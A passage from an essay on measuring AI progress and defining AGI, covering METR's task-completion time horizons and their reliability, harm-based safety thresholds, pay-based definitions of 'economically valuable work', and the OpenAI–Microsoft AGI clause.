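This is a good objection to using the levels as a measure of progress in transport. But the levels may still describe each car correctly, and a driver still needs to know who is supposed to be watching the road. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whether shared standards for AGI might similarly steer everyone towards one future for AI, chosen by experts with little input from the people most likely to suffer from it. That worry would remain even if DeepMind's levels measured intelligence perfectly.

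### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizon uses working time instead of intelligence. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length means how long a skilled person needs for the task, not how long the model can run. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays people with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The AI model then tries each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the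 curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This has the same form as the formula from item response theory, with the horizon as the model's ability and the task's length as its difficulty. However, METR bases difficulty on how long people take, while Epoch's index estimates it from AI systems' scores.

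Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.6. Its chance of success is 50% on a four-hour task, 77% on a one-hour task and 23% on a 16-hour task. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 48 minutes.

These numbers can help someone decide whether to use a model. Suppose a programmer would need four hours to do a task, or half an hour to check the model's attempt, and the model fails half the time. If she tries the model first, she always spends half an hour checking, and she spends another four hours doing the task herself when the model fails. That averages 2.5 hours, so the model is worth trying. If checking took three hours, the average would be five hours and she should do the task herself. Whether the model is useful to her depends on how long checking takes, and a theory of intelligence would not help her work that out.

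*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate. If the faster rate continued for a year, that length would grow about tenfold.

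### How far to trust the horizon

A model's measured time horizon depends on which tasks METR includes. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used an expanded set of 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though the models hadn't changed. METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and to chance. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131, with mostly the same models.

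Long tasks are a particular problem because paying people to do them is expensive. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that lasted eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. By May it had warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable, so it needed longer tasks to measure a model like Astra.

Even the timed tasks can introduce error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical, by about as much as people usually differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A ten-hour horizon might then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast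 AI is improving than of how long a task AI can do today.

Equal multiples of time also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Hours have a fixed length, unlike DeepMind's levels, but they still don't measure how much more able one model is than another.

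METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually mark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he inferred for the same models on METR's tasks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures put the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

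The comparison isn't quite fair to METR. METR hadn't measured the longer horizons directly, so Naam inferred them from scores on Epoch's index. Real requests can also be impossible or badly explained, so a failure isn't always the model's fault. Still, METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

The November update tested this more directly by adding work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's new tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Companies can train a model by trial and error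 on problems with checkable answers, but this is harder when nobody knows for months whether an answer was good.

All this limits what we can conclude from the horizon even about software, and we can conclude much less from it about intelligence in general. METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of a week in programming might have one of minutes in other work. The length of a task also doesn't measure how much thought it takes. Typing up a long handwritten diary and finding a subtle error in a proof might both take someone a day. METR does rule out some padding, such as counting a thousand one-hour maths problems as a single 1,000-hour task, because people could divide the problems among themselves.

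### Thresholds based on harm

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds according to the harm a system could enable, and the companies use these thresholds to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which GPT-6 Astra has reached.

A company can apply the threshold without knowing whether a system is intelligent. A program that could only break into computers might cross it, while a brilliant general assistant that was very bad at hacking would stay below it. That result is sensible in a ranking of danger, though it would be absurd in a ranking of intelligence.

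The people who set a safety threshold can also deliberately err on the side of caution. A smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast is annoying, but one that misses a fire is much worse, so manufacturers accept some false alarms. Similarly, a company might treat a model as dangerous when the evidence is unclear. Someone trying to measure intelligence accurately would have no such reason to overestimate it.

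How much harm a model can do also depends on the rest of the world. Suppose programmers used a new model to find and repair most of the security holes it could exploit. The model would then be less dangerous but just as capable. A label like "Critical" could therefore go out of date without any change to the model, so it isn't a permanent score for ability.

Harm-based thresholds still need good tests. A model may fail to break into a network because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools, and only the first reason should reassure anyone. This is a problem of construct validity, but a narrower one than measuring intelligence poses. Testers have to find out whether the model could carry out a certain kind of attack, but they don't have to decide whether attacking computers is part of intelligence.

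### "Economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", a standard taken from the labour market. This resembles Nils Nilsson's 2005 "employment test", which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe as measuring progress by the fraction of people's jobs that machines could do acceptably.

Pay is some guide to which work matters, but it doesn't determine what "most" means. An economy might have 60 carers who earn $20,000 a year each and 40 office workers who earn $60,000 each. An AI system that outperformed all the office workers and none of the carers would cover 40% of the workers but 67% of the pay. It would be an AGI if "most" means most of the pay, but not if it means most of the workers.

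The value of the work might also fall once AI can do it. If the system did all the office work for a tenth of the price, spending on it would drop from $2.4 million to $240,000, while the carers would still earn $1.2 million. Office work would then be 17% of the total, and the system would no longer outperform people at most of the economically valuable work. Anyone using the definition would have to specify which year's prices to use, just as Genewein and colleagues had to choose a year's technology when they defined superintelligence.

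The definition could be useful to someone planning for unemployment or tax revenue. It has gaps as a measure of intelligence because it gives no weight to unpaid work. Bringing up a child takes the same abilities whether a parent or a paid nanny does it. Wages also depend on how many people can do a job and how much customers can afford, not just on how much thinking the job takes.

### The AGI clause

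OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft turned the definition of AGI into a legal question. According to The Enlightened Spectator's *Artificial General Intelligence*, Microsoft invested at least $13 billion but would lose commercial access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the authority to decide when that had happened.

This gave the two companies opposite interests in the meaning of a vague term. It also mattered who was on OpenAI's board, because the board had the power to declare AGI. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, with a reconstituted board. Earlier that year, Altman had described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which isn't the charter's definition.

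A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. The agreement isn't public, so this relies on The Information's account of documents it obtained.

That figure makes some sense in a contract, though people often mock it. Investors want to know when they will have earned enough, and accountants can count profits, although the parties could still argue over whether a system is "capable of generating" profits that nobody has made yet. The figure would not work as a measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a program that only chose which adverts to show people. A far more intelligent system might never earn anyone that much if its owner gave it away, or if several rivals sold equally good ones cheaply.

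In October 2025 the companies agreed on an expert panel, so OpenAI would no longer be the only judge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a criterion is less suitable as a public standard when its author profits from it, though that doesn't make it false. A panel could judge more fairly than a company whose income depended on the answer. But it couldn't apply a definition fairly without being given one, and The Enlightened Spectator notes that OpenAI's website didn't publish the full terms of the revised clause.

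The profit figure is fairly easy to check but has little to do with what most people mean by AGI. The panel of experts could consider everything people mean by it, so its members might never agree. The terms of April 2026, the latest that the companies have announced, avoid both problems because the remaining payments no longer depend on technological milestones. The payments follow a schedule of dates and amounts, so nobody has to define AGI.

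### Whose use counts?

Critics can reply that these scales still depend on a judgement, now about what to measure. METR tests programming rather than nursing. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold covers break-ins but not the loss of jobs, and its charter counts paid work but not unpaid work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI always depend on what is "valuable to some group of people", and that anyone who calls a standard useful should explain whom it is useful to. These scales still need that explanation, even though they avoid the word "intelligence".

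Somebody still has to choose, as the critics say, but the choice is now about a purpose, which people can defend or attack. METR concentrates on software and machine learning partly because it wants to know how far AI could automate AI research. Someone might object that it should worry about something else, or that its tasks are a poor guide to real research. Evidence can help with the second objection, and Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google is an attempt to provide some. It is much harder to think of evidence that would settle whether musical ability should count towards intelligence.

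Disagreements about purpose are also easier to accept. A hospital and a haulage company can use different scales without either being wrong, because they are measuring different things. But when two scales of general intelligence rank systems differently, people want to know which is right, because both are supposed to measure the same thing.

The weak form of the presupposition argument therefore doesn't apply to scales like these, because it concerns people who choose tasks to rate general intelligence. A company that wants to know whether a model can break into a bank isn't doing that. But this defence works only while people remember what the scale is for. METR explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do every intellectual task a person can do in two hours. Even so, Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review found people often misread the chart. Microsoft and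 OpenAI made such confusion more likely by using the term "AGI" in a contract about money. If the reported figure is right, they could have written "$100 billion in profits" instead.
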